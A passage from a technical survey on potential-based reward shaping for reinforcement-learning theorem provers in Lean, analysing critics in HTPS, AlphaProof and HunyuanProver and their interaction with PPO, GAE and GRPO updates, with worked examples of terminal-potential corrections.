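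By contrast, a policy that tries to finish from the same state succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise times out in a state with score 0.1. With the product as potential and γ = 1, the returns depend on which endings the designer assigns zero potential.

| Endings set to zero | Proof | Failed try | Average when trying | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.04 | 0.6 |
| Finished proofs only | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
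| All | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.40 | −0.2 |

Correcting only the finished proofs is worse here than correcting nothing, because it removes the extra reward for a proof but keeps the reward for stalling. Stalling then has a higher expected return than trying to finish the proof whenever the chance of finishing is below 78 per cent, compared with about 37 per cent with no correction. If the potential is set to zero at every ending, the last useless tactic has a shaping reward of −0.8, so stalling has a return of −0.2 and trying is better however small the chance of finishing.

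If the critic gave the exact chance of finishing from each state, stalling would never beat trying, even without a correction. The HTPS critic would probably overestimate that chance, because it is trained on the results of a whole search that tries many alternatives at each goal, while the prover in this example makes one attempt. Its score also doesn't take the remaining budget into account, so it can be high for a state that the prover reaches one tactic before the timeout.

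The per-goal version makes the problem worse. A prover that stops after `constructor` has two open goals, each scored 0.9, so a timeout there returns 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, while completing the proof returns only 0.8. Stalling would be better even for a prover that could finish with certainty, and splitting the goals further would increase the return from stalling.

Kim and Yun's published training set-up creates a milder incentive of this kind. It drops the small penalties for the tactics of a failed proof if Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check the proof. A failed attempt therefore scores up to 0.1 per tactic better if it times out than if Lean rejects it.

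Grześ shows that, with γ = 1, any constant potential works as well as zero if it is the same at every ending. The designer could therefore keep the 1 at finished proofs by also assigning 1 to every dead end and timeout. With γ below 1, a positive constant would favour attempts that end early, including failures, so zero is safer.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of this correction: when only the goal carries a reward, setting the potential to zero at every ending gives all failed attempts the same return. In the last row of the table, stalling at 0.8 and failing at 0.1 both return −0.2. The method in that paper keeps nonzero potentials at the end, so it loses the guarantee. A prover fails most of its attempts at a hard theorem, and if it learned only from the total return of each attempt, it could not tell which failures came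 close to a proof. The rewards for individual steps still contain the critic's information, so the prover needs a learning method that uses them.

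## AlphaProof: a value function that counts the tactics still to come

AlphaProof's critic estimates how many tactics a proof still needs, as a negative number. Unlike with the HTPS critic, a finished proof therefore naturally scores 0, as the terminal condition requires. However, when a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch towards the return, whereas the 1999 theorem assumes that the return is a plain sum of rewards. Shaping can still preserve the ranking of policies, but only if the training code adds the shaping term at the right point in the calculation.

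### The return of a proof that branches

Hubert and colleagues give a reward of −1 for each tactic and do not discount it. As long as a proof has only one open goal at a time, its return is minus the number of tactics still to come. If a tactic leaves several independent subgoals, the state takes the return of its worst subgoal. For a tactic that replaces the goal g with the subgoals g₁, …, g_k, the return is

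G(g) = −1 + min(G(g₁), …, G(g_k)),

where the minimum counts as 0 if the tactic closes g. The return of a whole proof is therefore minus the number of tactics on its longest branch. In the longer version of the running example, `intro h`, `obtain` and `constructor` lead to the goals Q and P, and one `exact` closes each of them. The proof has five tactics, but each branch has only four, so the return is −4.

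Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding the subgoals' returns would be more natural. They chose the minimum return because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that need five tactics each, and another leaves subgoals that need eight and one. The first proof has 11 tactics and a return of −6, while the second has 10 tactics and a return of −9. The first proof is therefore preferred, although it is one tactic longer.

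*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open-source prover modelled on AlphaProof. It uses a simpler form of AlphaProof's objective, in which the reward for a finished proof is minus the depth of its tree.

### How the network learns

AlphaProof's policy and critic share a network with 3 billion parameters. An encoder processes the proof state, and a decoder generates six candidate tactics at a time. The critic, called the value head, is a second output on top of the encoder. It produces a probability distribution over 64 bins that represent different returns.

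The network first trains on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. The value head also trains on the Mathlib proofs, which provide its first estimates of how many tactics remain. In the main phase, AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Each new statement gets a budget of 250 search steps. Each recent failure raises the budget by 17 per cent, up to a limit of 16,000 steps.

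After a successful search, the policy learns to reproduce the tactics in the proof, and the value head learns to predict the return from each goal in it. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the policy's error is weighted by 1 in training and the value head's by 0.001. Wang and colleagues, whose prover follows a similar design with 32 bins, gave the value head a much larger relative weight, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.05 during training. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so neither the policy nor the value head learns from them.

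The policy learns by imitation, as in HTPS, so its update contains no reward to shape. The reward of −1 affects the policy only indirectly, because the critic steers the search towards short proofs, which the policy then imitates. A prover that used this critic as a potential would have to learn from returns instead. Nobody has published such a prover, but AlphaProof's definition of the return is enough to work out when the guarantee would hold.

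### Retraining the network around one problem

For problems that ordinary search fails to solve, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of Lean variants of each problem, including simplifications, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the trained network then trains on the problem and its variants with the same kind of reinforcement learning as before. All of this training stops once the copy proves the original problem.

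The table gives the percentage of problems solved at different computing budgets, measured in hours or days on one Google TPU chip. The Olympiad set contains 258 past problems, excluding geometry, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from an undergraduate competition.

| Method and budget per problem | MiniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
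| Test-time training, 50 days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training, 500 days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Test-time training helped most on the two harder sets, but it required a very large amount of compute. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7 per cent of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3 per cent of those in combinatorics.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of test-time training, far longer than human contestants get. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold.

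These results measure the whole system and don't isolate the critic's contribution. In the similar prover by Wang and colleagues, the critic contributed little at test time.

### Shaping each branch separately

Suppose the training code gives each branch its own shaping reward. Let c be the critic's score and γ = 1, as in AlphaProof's return. The branch from g to the subgoal gᵢ receives c(gᵢ) − c(g), and a tactic that closes g receives 0 − c(g). The shaped return is

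G′(g) = −1 + minᵢ [c(gᵢ) − c(g) + G′(gᵢ)].

This differs from the true return only by the score of the goal itself:

G′(g) = G(g) − c(g).

The proof starts at the ends of the branches. If one tactic closes g, then G(g) = −1 and G′(g) = −1 − c(g), so the formula holds. Now take a goal whose subgoals all satisfy the formula, and replace G′(gᵢ) with G(gᵢ) − c(gᵢ):

G′(g) = −1 + minᵢ [c(gᵢ) − c(g) + G(gᵢ) − c(gᵢ)].

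In each bracket, the subgoal's score cancels before the minimum compares the branches. The term −c(g) is the same in every bracket, so it can move outside:

G′(g) = −1 + minᵢ G(gᵢ) − c(g) = G(g) − c(g).

Repeating this step back to the starting theorem shows that shaping subtracts the same amount, that theorem's score, from the return of every complete proof. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, as in the 1999 shaping theorem.

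This method subtracts a goal's score once on every branch that leaves the goal, unlike the per-goal reward analysed for HTPS. However, only one of those branches determines the minimum.

As with that reward, the critic may change during the proof, as long as each goal keeps the score it was given when a tactic created it.

### Shaping once per tactic

Reinforcement-learning code normally computes one reward per action. To shape AlphaProof's return that way, the designer needs one potential for the whole set of subgoals. The lowest of their scores is a natural choice, because the return already takes the minimum over branches. The shaping reward for the tactic is then minᵢ c(gᵢ) − c(g), but the code adds it outside the minimum over branches, and this can change which tactic is best.

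A tactic might leave two subgoals, A and B, neither of which splits again. The critic might be too optimistic about A and too pessimistic about B.

| | Subgoal A | Subgoal B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Critic's score | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Shaped return (true return minus score) | −2 | 3 | −2 |

The tactic's true return is −1 − 5 = −6. Its shaped return, leaving out the common offset −c(g), is

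−1 + (−5) + (−2) = −8.

Another tactic leads to a proof without any splits and has a true return of −7. Its shaped return, leaving out the same offset, is also −7. The prover would choose this tactic even though its proof is one step longer than the longest branch of the other tactic's proof.

The critic's lowest score belongs to B but the lowest shaped return belongs to A, so the calculation wrongly combines numbers from two branches. Adding the shaping before taking the minimum keeps each branch's numbers together, giving −3 − 2 = −5 for A and −5 + 3 = −2 for B. The minimum is then −5, and the tactic gets its correct return of −6.

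The sum of two minima is never greater than the minimum of the sums, so this error always penalizes tactics that split a goal, which would undermine the purpose of the minimum rule. If every score is within ε of the true return, one split can lower the shaped return by at most 2ε. The error is zero if the critic is perfect or is wrong by the same amount on every subgoal. But the returns of two proofs may differ by only 1, so uneven errors of slightly more than half a tactic can reverse a choice, and errors from several splits can add up.

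A single reward per tactic is safe if the training code also gives a shaping reward for turning to a subgoal, which is a separate move with no penalty in the search tree of Wang and colleagues. This extra reward equals the subgoal's score minus the potential of the whole set of subgoals. In the example, the shaping reward is −3 − (−5) = 2 for turning to A and 0 for turning to B. The branch totals become 2 − 2 = 0 and 0 + 3 = 3, with a minimum of 0, and the tactic's shaped return is −1 − 5 + 0 = −6. This works for any potential of the set, because the set's potential cancels on each branch.

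*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes proof search as a minimax problem, similar to a game in which the prover chooses a tactic and an opponent chooses which subgoal the prover has to prove. Shaping has to cover the opponent's moves as well as the prover's.

### Shaped values inside the search

Even correct shaping could disturb AlphaProof's search if the designer trained the value head on shaped returns. The search converts the value V of a tactic into a number between 0 and 1,

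Q = 0.99^(−V − 1),

and adds a bonus for tactics it has rarely tried. The factor 0.99 appears only in this formula and does not discount the reward.

Suppose the current goal has a score of −20. Shaping raises the value of every tactic there by 20, which multiplies every Q by about 1.22. Their order stays the same, but the exploration bonus doesn't grow with them, so the search explores less. The search's selection rule depends on absolute values, and the 2012 theorem excludes such rules. The designer can avoid the problem by training the search's value head on unshaped returns and using shaped returns only to train the policy.

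### Timeouts and unprovable goals

A step-counting critic should score a finished proof at or near 0, and the training code can set the potential there to exactly 0. At a timeout, the critic still estimates how many tactics remain, so the code has to replace that estimate with 0 too. Otherwise, as with the HTPS critic, a policy that stalls in a state that looks nearly finished could rank above one that finds proofs. When a proof has split into several goals, the code has to set the potential to 0 for every open goal, including those the prover has not yet worked on.

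Before a prover can learn from failed attempts, AlphaProof's task reward needs a penalty for unproved goals. The penalty must be worse than the return of any allowed proof. Without it, a failed attempt can score better than a proof, because the return counts only the tactics on the longest branch. For example, a prover with a budget of ten tactics could split the theorem into many subgoals and do a little work on each. If its longest branch had four tactics at the timeout, its return would be −4, better than the −8 for a complete proof of eight tactics in a row. AlphaProof avoids this problem by discarding failed attempts. Correct shaping would not fix the problem, because it preserves the ranking that the task reward defines.

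The same applies to tactics that combine many operations. Wang and colleagues compared versions of their prover on 151 problems that every version solved. During reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, but the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean's median time to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. They conclude that the prover learned more direct proofs and also packed more operations into each tactic. A reward of −1 per tactic encourages both changes, and so would a correctly shaped version of that reward.

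Discarding failures also means that AlphaProof's critic gets its training targets only from goals the prover has proved, so nothing directly trains it to give a low score to a goal that has no proof. If a false goal resembles an easy one, the critic may predict that only two tactics remain. Used as a potential, that score would at first steer the prover towards a dead end. AlphaProof does learn from disproofs, but it treats them as proofs of the negated statement. The Harmonic Team train their critic on proven states and on nearby states that the prover has disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort, which should make it better at recognising dead ends.

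Even for provable goals, the targets count the tactics in the proof the search found, which may not be the shortest. In one training run, Kripner and Straka could remove unnecessary tactics from 59 per cent of the proofs longer than one tactic. NanoProof removes such tactics before storing a proof, so its critic learns from less inflated counts.

### A starting offset measured in tactics

The starting offset of a step-counting critic can matter a lot in test-time training. As the network learns from variants of a problem, its estimate for the original can change by many tactics, even before it proves the original. With the HTPS critic, by contrast, the offsets of two attempts can differ by at most 1.

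Suppose the critic scores the problem −30 at the start of one attempt, which produces a proof of 20 tactics in a row. The shaped return is −20 + 30 = 10. After more training, the critic scores the same problem −18, and a new attempt produces a proof of 15 tactics, with a shaped return of −15 + 18 = 3. A designer who kept the proof with the highest shaped return would keep the longer one.

Removing the starting offset, as proposed for bootstrapped shaping, gives returns of −20 and −15 and restores the right order.

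### Provability and distance in HunyuanProver

In *HUNYUANPROVER*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of critic for one Lean prover, developed at Tencent. The provability critic learns to predict +1 for states from which the search reached a proof and −1 for the others. The distance critic predicts the number of steps left, capped at 64.

The distance critic makes its prediction in stages, because exact counts are hard to learn for complicated states. In a small version that covers 1 to 8, it represents 6 by choosing the upper half (5 to 8), then the range 5 to 6, and finally 6. Nearby numbers often share their first choices, so the network can get the rough distance right even when it misses the exact count.

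Li and colleagues tested three versions of the prover on the 244 MiniF2F problems. The baseline ranked states by the policy's confidence in its tactics, and the other two each used a critic to guide search. The provability critic ran with Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to the same state many times. The baseline and the distance critic ran with best-first search, which visits each state once. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

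| Prover version | Policy confidence | Distance critic | Provability critic, with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61.1 | – | 62.3 |
| 14 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| 16 | 64.8 | 68.4 | – |

The distance critic solved seven more problems than the baseline with version 14 and nine more with version 16. Only the score changed in these comparisons, so the gains are the clearest evidence here that a step-counting critic can help. The provability critic's lead of two problems in version 14 could be due to the different search method.

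The two critics would need different corrections to serve as potentials. The provability critic scores a finished proof near +1, so the code has to replace that score with 0. For the distance critic, the potential is minus the predicted number of steps. Its smallest count is 1, so the code has to assign 0 to a finished proof separately. Both potentials must also be 0 at timeouts. Limiting the count to 64 keeps the distance potential bounded, but a tactic that shortens the remaining proof from 90 steps to 70 gets no shaping reward because both states have the same score.

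Which critic is better depends on the task reward. With −1 per tactic, a distance critic approximates V*, the potential that Ng et al. recommended. The provability critic can change the reward by at most 2 per step, which gives little guidance about proof length when proofs take dozens of tactics. With a reward of 1 for success, the distance critic's scores are too large. One revised prediction could change a step's reward by 20, and although these changes cancel by the end of the episode, they would add a lot of noise to learning. Dividing the distance critic's scores by 64 would avoid this without affecting policy invariance.

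A distance critic also has no natural training target for a state from which the prover never found a proof, whereas the provability critic learns to output −1 there. A designer could combine the two scores in one potential, since a potential can be any function of the state.

### Which provers still train a value network

Several recent Lean provers still train a value network. NanoProof and the prover by Wang and colleagues, both published in late 2026, use the same kind of critic as AlphaProof. NanoProof solved 50.8 per cent of MiniF2F with 16 attempts per problem. It used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

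Harmonic's Aristotle system uses one large language model both to propose tactics and to estimate values. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Like AlphaProof, it first works on the subgoal that looks hardest, and it can retrain on its own attempts at a problem. It also uses language-model reasoning to come up with lemmas to prove, so its Olympiad score doesn't show how much the value function contributed.

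Value networks also appear outside Lean and Isabelle. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes a prover for Tamarin, a tool that analyses security protocols. Its policy and critic share an encoder that takes as input only the list of proof methods that apply in the current state, because encoding the full state took too much computation. Two states with the same list therefore get the same score. The score is still a function of the state, so it could serve as a potential, although it may give poor guidance.

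Many of the strongest provers use no trained critic. Kripner and Straka describe one, BFS-Prover, which searches step by step with a large pretrained policy and solved 73 per cent of MiniF2F. They also cite Goedel-Prover-V2 (88.1 per cent) and Seed-Prover (99.6 per cent), which treat proving mainly as text generation. They consider it an open question whether small models with search can compete with large language models given the same amount of compute.

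AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, provides similar evidence. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes how its general language models write Lean proofs and revise them using the compiler's errors. The full version, which can also call AlphaProof on individual subgoals, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

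A basic version, without AlphaProof or any ranking of partial proofs, later solved the same nine problems. AlphaProof alone solved none of them. The full version cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic version on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others in the comparison. The full version had already solved all nine problems, so the test could not show whether the basic version can solve problems that the full version cannot. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained systems towards simple loops around capable language models.

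The full version of AlphaProof Nexus scores unfinished proofs with a general language model instead of a trained value network. The model compares partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the results into Elo ratings. The value function in *Compile to Compress* also learns from pairwise comparisons. Such scores have no natural zero, so using them as potentials would require setting the final potential to 0 whether the proof attempt succeeds or fails. Elo ratings also change when new partial proofs join the comparison, so the code would have to record the rating it used on entering each state.

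None of the recent Isabelle provers covered here trains a network to score proof states. *IsabeLLM* (2026) pairs a language model with Sledgehammer, Isabelle's tool for calling automated provers, to repair failed steps. *HybridProver* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, but it needs no critic because it trains with GRPO on 16 candidate proofs per theorem. Its reward depends on whether Isabelle accepts the proof and includes a penalty for undesirable patterns.

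*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) presents the closest case, Isabellm, a prover for ordinary laptops. Isabellm ranks partial proofs by their number of open subgoals. An optional component learns from logs of past searches to estimate the value of a tactic in a given state, with rewards for reducing the number of subgoals or completing the proof. Isabellm uses these estimates to decide which tactics to try first. Because the estimates depend on both the state and the tactic, a designer would have to turn them into a potential on states before using them for shaping, as with any state–tactic critic.

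## Policy-gradient training, where the critic may already be in the update

HTPS and AlphaProof learn by imitating proofs, so their updates contain no reward to shape. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO learn from rewards, and a designer could add a critic's score differences to those rewards in a few lines of code. But correct shaping changes less in either method than a designer might expect, because PPO already subtracts a critic's scores from the returns, and GRPO subtracts a group average, which removes the offset that shaping adds for the starting state.

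### The baseline

A policy-gradient method lets the policy attempt some theorems, then makes each tactic it used more or less likely. The update is the average over attempts of

Σ_t Ψ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where π(a_t | s_t) is the policy's probability of choosing tactic a_t in state s_t, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the network's parameters must move to raise that probability. The weight Ψ_t sets the size and sign of the change.

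The simplest weight is the return that follows the tactic. With a reward of 1 for a proof, this reinforces every tactic in a successful attempt equally, however easy the theorem was. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return from the state. If the policy proves a theorem 20 per cent of the time and the baseline is 0.2, tactics in a successful attempt have weight 0.8 and those in a failed attempt −0.2.

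The baseline doesn't change the update on average. The probabilities of all tactics in a state add up to 1, so a weight that is the same for every tactic has no net effect. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves this for any baseline that depends only on what happened before the policy chose the tactic. The 2012 theorem requires much the same of a changing potential. A critic that changes during an attempt can therefore serve as a baseline, as long as it hasn't already trained on the outcome of that attempt.

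### Advantage estimation as shaping

The ideal weight is the advantage, the amount by which a tactic's expected return exceeds the policy's average from that state. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced and PPO commonly uses, estimates it from the quantity

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where V is the critic. As Schulman and colleagues point out, this is the shaped reward with the critic as potential. Their estimate adds up the shaped rewards from step t onwards with an extra discount λ between 0 and 1:

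Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

With λ = 1, the critic's scores cancel as in the 1999 theorem, leaving

Â_t = (r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …) − V(s_t).

This is the full return minus the baseline. Adding the critic's differences to the reward and then using full returns therefore does no more than subtract the baseline. If the training code already subtracts V(s_t), shaping subtracts it a second time. The update is still correct on average but noisier. For example, in a state with score 0.8, the weight would be −0.6 after a proof and −1.6 after a failure, instead of 0.2 and −0.8.

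PPO trains its critic on the rewards it receives, so after shaping the critic would adapt. Let Φ be the potential and W the critic that PPO trains on the shaped rewards. Then

δ_t = r_t + γ[Φ(s_(t+1)) + W(s_(t+1))] − [Φ(s_t) + W(s_t)].

Shaping with Φ thus gives the same weights as unshaped training with the critic Φ + W. If Φ equals the policy's true value, the correct W is zero everywhere. A good potential therefore starts PPO's critic closer to the correct values, much as a potential is equivalent to starting values for a table in Wiewiora's result. Changing the potential during training can undo part of this benefit. If retraining raises Φ by 0.3 in some state, Φ + W is also 0.3 higher there until W adjusts.

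### When λ is below 1

A smaller λ makes the estimate less noisy because the estimate then depends less on the random choices later in the attempt. In the three-tactic proof with scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the tactics' weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with λ = 1, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 with λ = 0.

But the critic's scores no longer cancel, because each difference uses the discount γ while the sum uses γλ. Collecting the terms for each state shows that the critic contributes

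−V(s_t) + γ(1 − λ)[V(s_(t+1)) + γλV(s_(t+2)) + (γλ)²V(s_(t+3)) + …].

The first term is the baseline. The rest depends on the states the attempt reaches after the tactic, so it can favour one tactic over another. If the critic is accurate, its scores for those states replace the later rewards that λ discounts, and the update is right on average, but an inaccurate critic biases the update.

In the earlier example, the starting state has score 0.2. One tactic leads to a dead end that the critic wrongly scores 0.9, and a sound tactic leads to states with score 0.1. In the dead end, the prover applies 20 more tactics without changing the score, then times out. On the sound route, the 20th further tactic completes the proof. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a proof, the weights are 0.7 − 0.9λ²⁰ for the dead-end tactic and −0.1 + 0.9λ²⁰ for the sound one.

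| λ | Tactic into the dead end | Sound tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | −0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

With λ = 0.95, the update favours the dead end, although the shaped problem has the same best policy as the original. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. The bias disappears if the critic learns that the dead end is worth nothing. A discount γ below 1 also biases the update when the aim is the undiscounted return, even with a perfect critic. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because lowering λ introduced less bias than lowering γ.

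PPO with an inaccurate critic and λ below 1 has this bias even if the method isn't called shaping. A designer can make PPO rely more on the critic's estimates at each step by lowering λ, without changing the reward.

### Comparing several attempts at one theorem

GRPO compares each attempt's return with the group average instead of a critic's estimate. It divides the difference by the group's standard deviation and weights every token in the attempt by the result. Dropping the critic roughly halves the memory needed and avoids relying on a critic that lags behind the policy, according to *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

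Suppose a prover makes four attempts, A to D, at a theorem that the critic scores 0.2, and two of them succeed. Correct shaping lowers all four returns by 0.2. The mean also falls by 0.2 and the standard deviation stays the same, so each attempt's weight in the update doesn't change. If a new critic version that scores the theorem 0.6 arrives before B and D begin, shaping lowers their returns by 0.6 but those of A and C by 0.2, and the offsets no longer cancel.

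| Attempt | Task return | Weight | Shaped return, one version | Weight | Shaped return, two versions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, proof | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.30 |
| B, proof | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| C, failure | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.56 |
| D, failure | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.6 | −1.30 |

With two versions, the update reinforces A more than twice as strongly as B, even though both are proofs. Proofs still rank above failures, because scores between 0 and 1 can shift a return by at most 1.

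The error is worse when all four attempts fail, as often happens with hard theorems. Without shaping, the returns are equal and the prover learns nothing from the group. With two critic versions, the shaped returns are −0.2, −0.6, −0.2 and −0.6, and the weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the gap irrelevant, so starting scores of 0.20 and 0.21 would produce the same weights. The prover would learn to imitate some failures and avoid others only because different critic versions scored them. Using one critic version for the whole group prevents this, as does removing the starting offset from each attempt.

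A potential that isn't zero at the end causes a similar problem. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes shaping for language models with a potential that is 0 for the question and a learned quality score for the response. The shaping rewards then add up to the finished response's score, which affects the comparison because it differs between attempts. The paper presents a policy-invariance theorem for this scheme, but the potential doesn't meet the terminal condition.

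*TACO* (2026) trains language models to use tools. After a tool call, it adds a reward equal to the change in a potential, defined as whether the model would answer correctly if it had to stop at that point. The paper proves the usual invariance result but claims no guarantee for the full method, which applies the reward to whole attempts under GRPO's normalization. *SHAPE* (2026) also derives advantages from potential differences, with a discount that depends on the length of the reasoning. These differences don't cancel unless the task reward has the same discount.

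### Credit for single tactics

Shaping can change a group-relative method if tactics in the same attempt get different weights. For example, the method can weight each tactic by the sum of the shaped rewards from that point to the end of the attempt. This sum is U_t − Φ(s_t), where U_t is the task reward still to come.

In the three-tactic proof, the weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A failed attempt that passes through the same three states and then times out has weights −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8, so the tactic chosen in the most promising state gets the most negative weight. These weights are the same as the λ = 1 weights, so shaping brings back the critic baseline that GRPO was designed to avoid. However, shaping does let the prover distinguish between failures with the same total return.

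Another method compares several tactics from the same state by their immediate shaped rewards, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The term −Φ(s) is the same for every tactic and cancels, so the prover learns to move to whichever state the critic scores highest. The update leaves out later rewards, so nothing in it corrects a mistaken score. The policy-invariance guarantee does not apply here because it concerns the return of a whole attempt.

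Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, train a step-by-step Lean prover, LeanListener, in this second way, but with the number of open goals in place of a critic. For each state in a human-written proof, the prover proposes eight tactics, and the training code adds the human's tactic if it is missing. GRPO then compares the eight or nine tactics. An invalid tactic earns 0, and a valid one earns

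2 ln(1 + e^(x/2)),

where x is the number of goals it removes. A tactic that closes one goal earns 1.95, one that leaves the number unchanged earns 1.39, and one that splits a goal in two earns 0.95.

This formula rewards every valid tactic, so the rewards would not cancel over a whole attempt, and a prover could earn more by repeating `symm`. Rajaee and colleagues avoid that problem by training on single steps. The formula also ranks a useless tactic above `constructor`, which splits a goal. The HTPS-style critic from the running example would raise its score from 0.8 to 0.81 after `constructor`, so it would rank the two tactics correctly.

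After training, the share of valid tactics among the prover's eight proposals rose from 41 to 51 per cent. The share of theorems it proved rose only from 52.8 to 53.2 per cent on the LeanDojo benchmark, and from 40.9 to 41.1 per cent on a harder set. It proved the same number of theorems in up to 20 per cent less time. The trained prover failed on only one of the theorems that the original could prove in one tactic, but it failed on more of those that needed several. Rajaee and colleagues suggest looking more than one step ahead, which an accurate critic's score would do in a single number.

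Kim and Yun tested both kinds of credit while training a model that writes whole proofs, with four attempts per theorem. Their main method compares each tactic's fixed score with the group's success rate and applies the difference to the tactic's first token. The table shows the percentage of MiniF2F problems solved with 64 attempts.

| Training signal | MiniF2F |
|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 57.9 |
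| Tactic scores only | 56.8 |
| Both | 59.2 |
| Cumulative tactic scores | 57.5 |

Kim and Yun found training with cumulative scores unstable, which they attribute to having no critic to reduce the noise. The scores themselves may also have contributed. Each tactic in an accepted proof receives 1, so the first tactic of a ten-tactic proof has a higher cumulative score than the first tactic of a three-tactic proof. Differences between critic scores would not favour long proofs in this way, so this result is weak evidence about them. The gain from combining both signals is also uncertain, because with a second model tactic scores alone did as well as the combination, at 57.8 per cent.

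### How recent Lean provers are trained

The step-by-step provers with the most developed critics don't use policy gradients. The provers by Wang and colleagues and by Kripner and Straka imitate proofs found by search, as AlphaProof does. This resembles a policy gradient that has no baseline and gives proofs a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, except that a search chose the tactics. The search in *Aristotle* follows expert iteration, where a policy similarly learns from the results of its own search.

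Some provers that write longer stretches of text use critic-based updates instead. *Seed-Prover* (2025) and *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) use VAPO, a variant of PPO with a learned critic. *Seed-Prover* gives a reward of 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, and adds a formatting penalty that encourages the model to prove lemmas first. *Seed-Prover 1.5*, which calls Lean as a tool while it works, gives 1 or −1. Shaping with the same critic would add little in either system, because the update already uses it.

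Group-relative updates are common too. *Leanabell-Prover* and its successor compare whole proofs. *OProver* (2026) lets a model revise its proof over several rounds after feedback from Lean, gives each round its own reward and normalizes rewards within the group. If each round were treated as one step and a critic scored the proof after each, the differences between successive scores could serve as shaping rewards.

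None of these provers adds differences of a learned critic's scores to its reward, and a search found no other Lean experiments that do. The nearest evidence comes from hand-made measures. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, rewarding reductions in the number of open goals did not improve on plain success-or-failure training, which had raised the model's score from 63.1 to 68.4 per cent. LeanListener gained less than half a percentage point from a similar measure. Both measures rate a tactic that usefully splits a goal below one that does nothing, which a good critic would not do.

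Such an experiment would also have to compete with systems that train no prover. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple loop in which general language models repeatedly revise their work using Lean's feedback. With GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of 672 Putnam problems. With an open-weight model, it matched AlphaProof's score of 50 out of 100 on a set of solved research conjectures, at an estimated cost of under 30 cents per problem.

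### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the return of every attempt by −c, so the best policy stays the same. It can still change how fast a prover learns, because it adds (γ − 1)c to the reward for each step before the last and −c to the reward for the last step.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) worked out what constant c to add to the potential for a Q-learner. The shaped reward should raise an action's value above its starting value if the action leads to a state with higher potential, and lower it otherwise. If the starting value is Q₀ and each ordinary step has reward r, c should satisfy (γ − 1)c = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

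They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal carried a reward, the right constant was the negative of the starting value, for starting values of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only that constant led to the shortest route within 250,000 steps.

With a reward of −1 per step and starting values of 0, the right constant was −20. With it, some runs learned very quickly and others not at all. This constant adds 20 to the reward of the last step, even when the episode ends by timeout, so some agents kept returning to where an earlier episode had timed out.

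Müller and Kudenko also used DQN, with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. In Mountain Car, where the reward is −1 per step, a constant of −100 gave the best policies. Using no constant also worked reliably, but the other constants they tried did not. In cart-pole, where the reward is 1 per step, negative constants left performance close to zero, probably because they rewarded the agent for letting the episode end. With a constant of zero or above, agents learned faster than without shaping.

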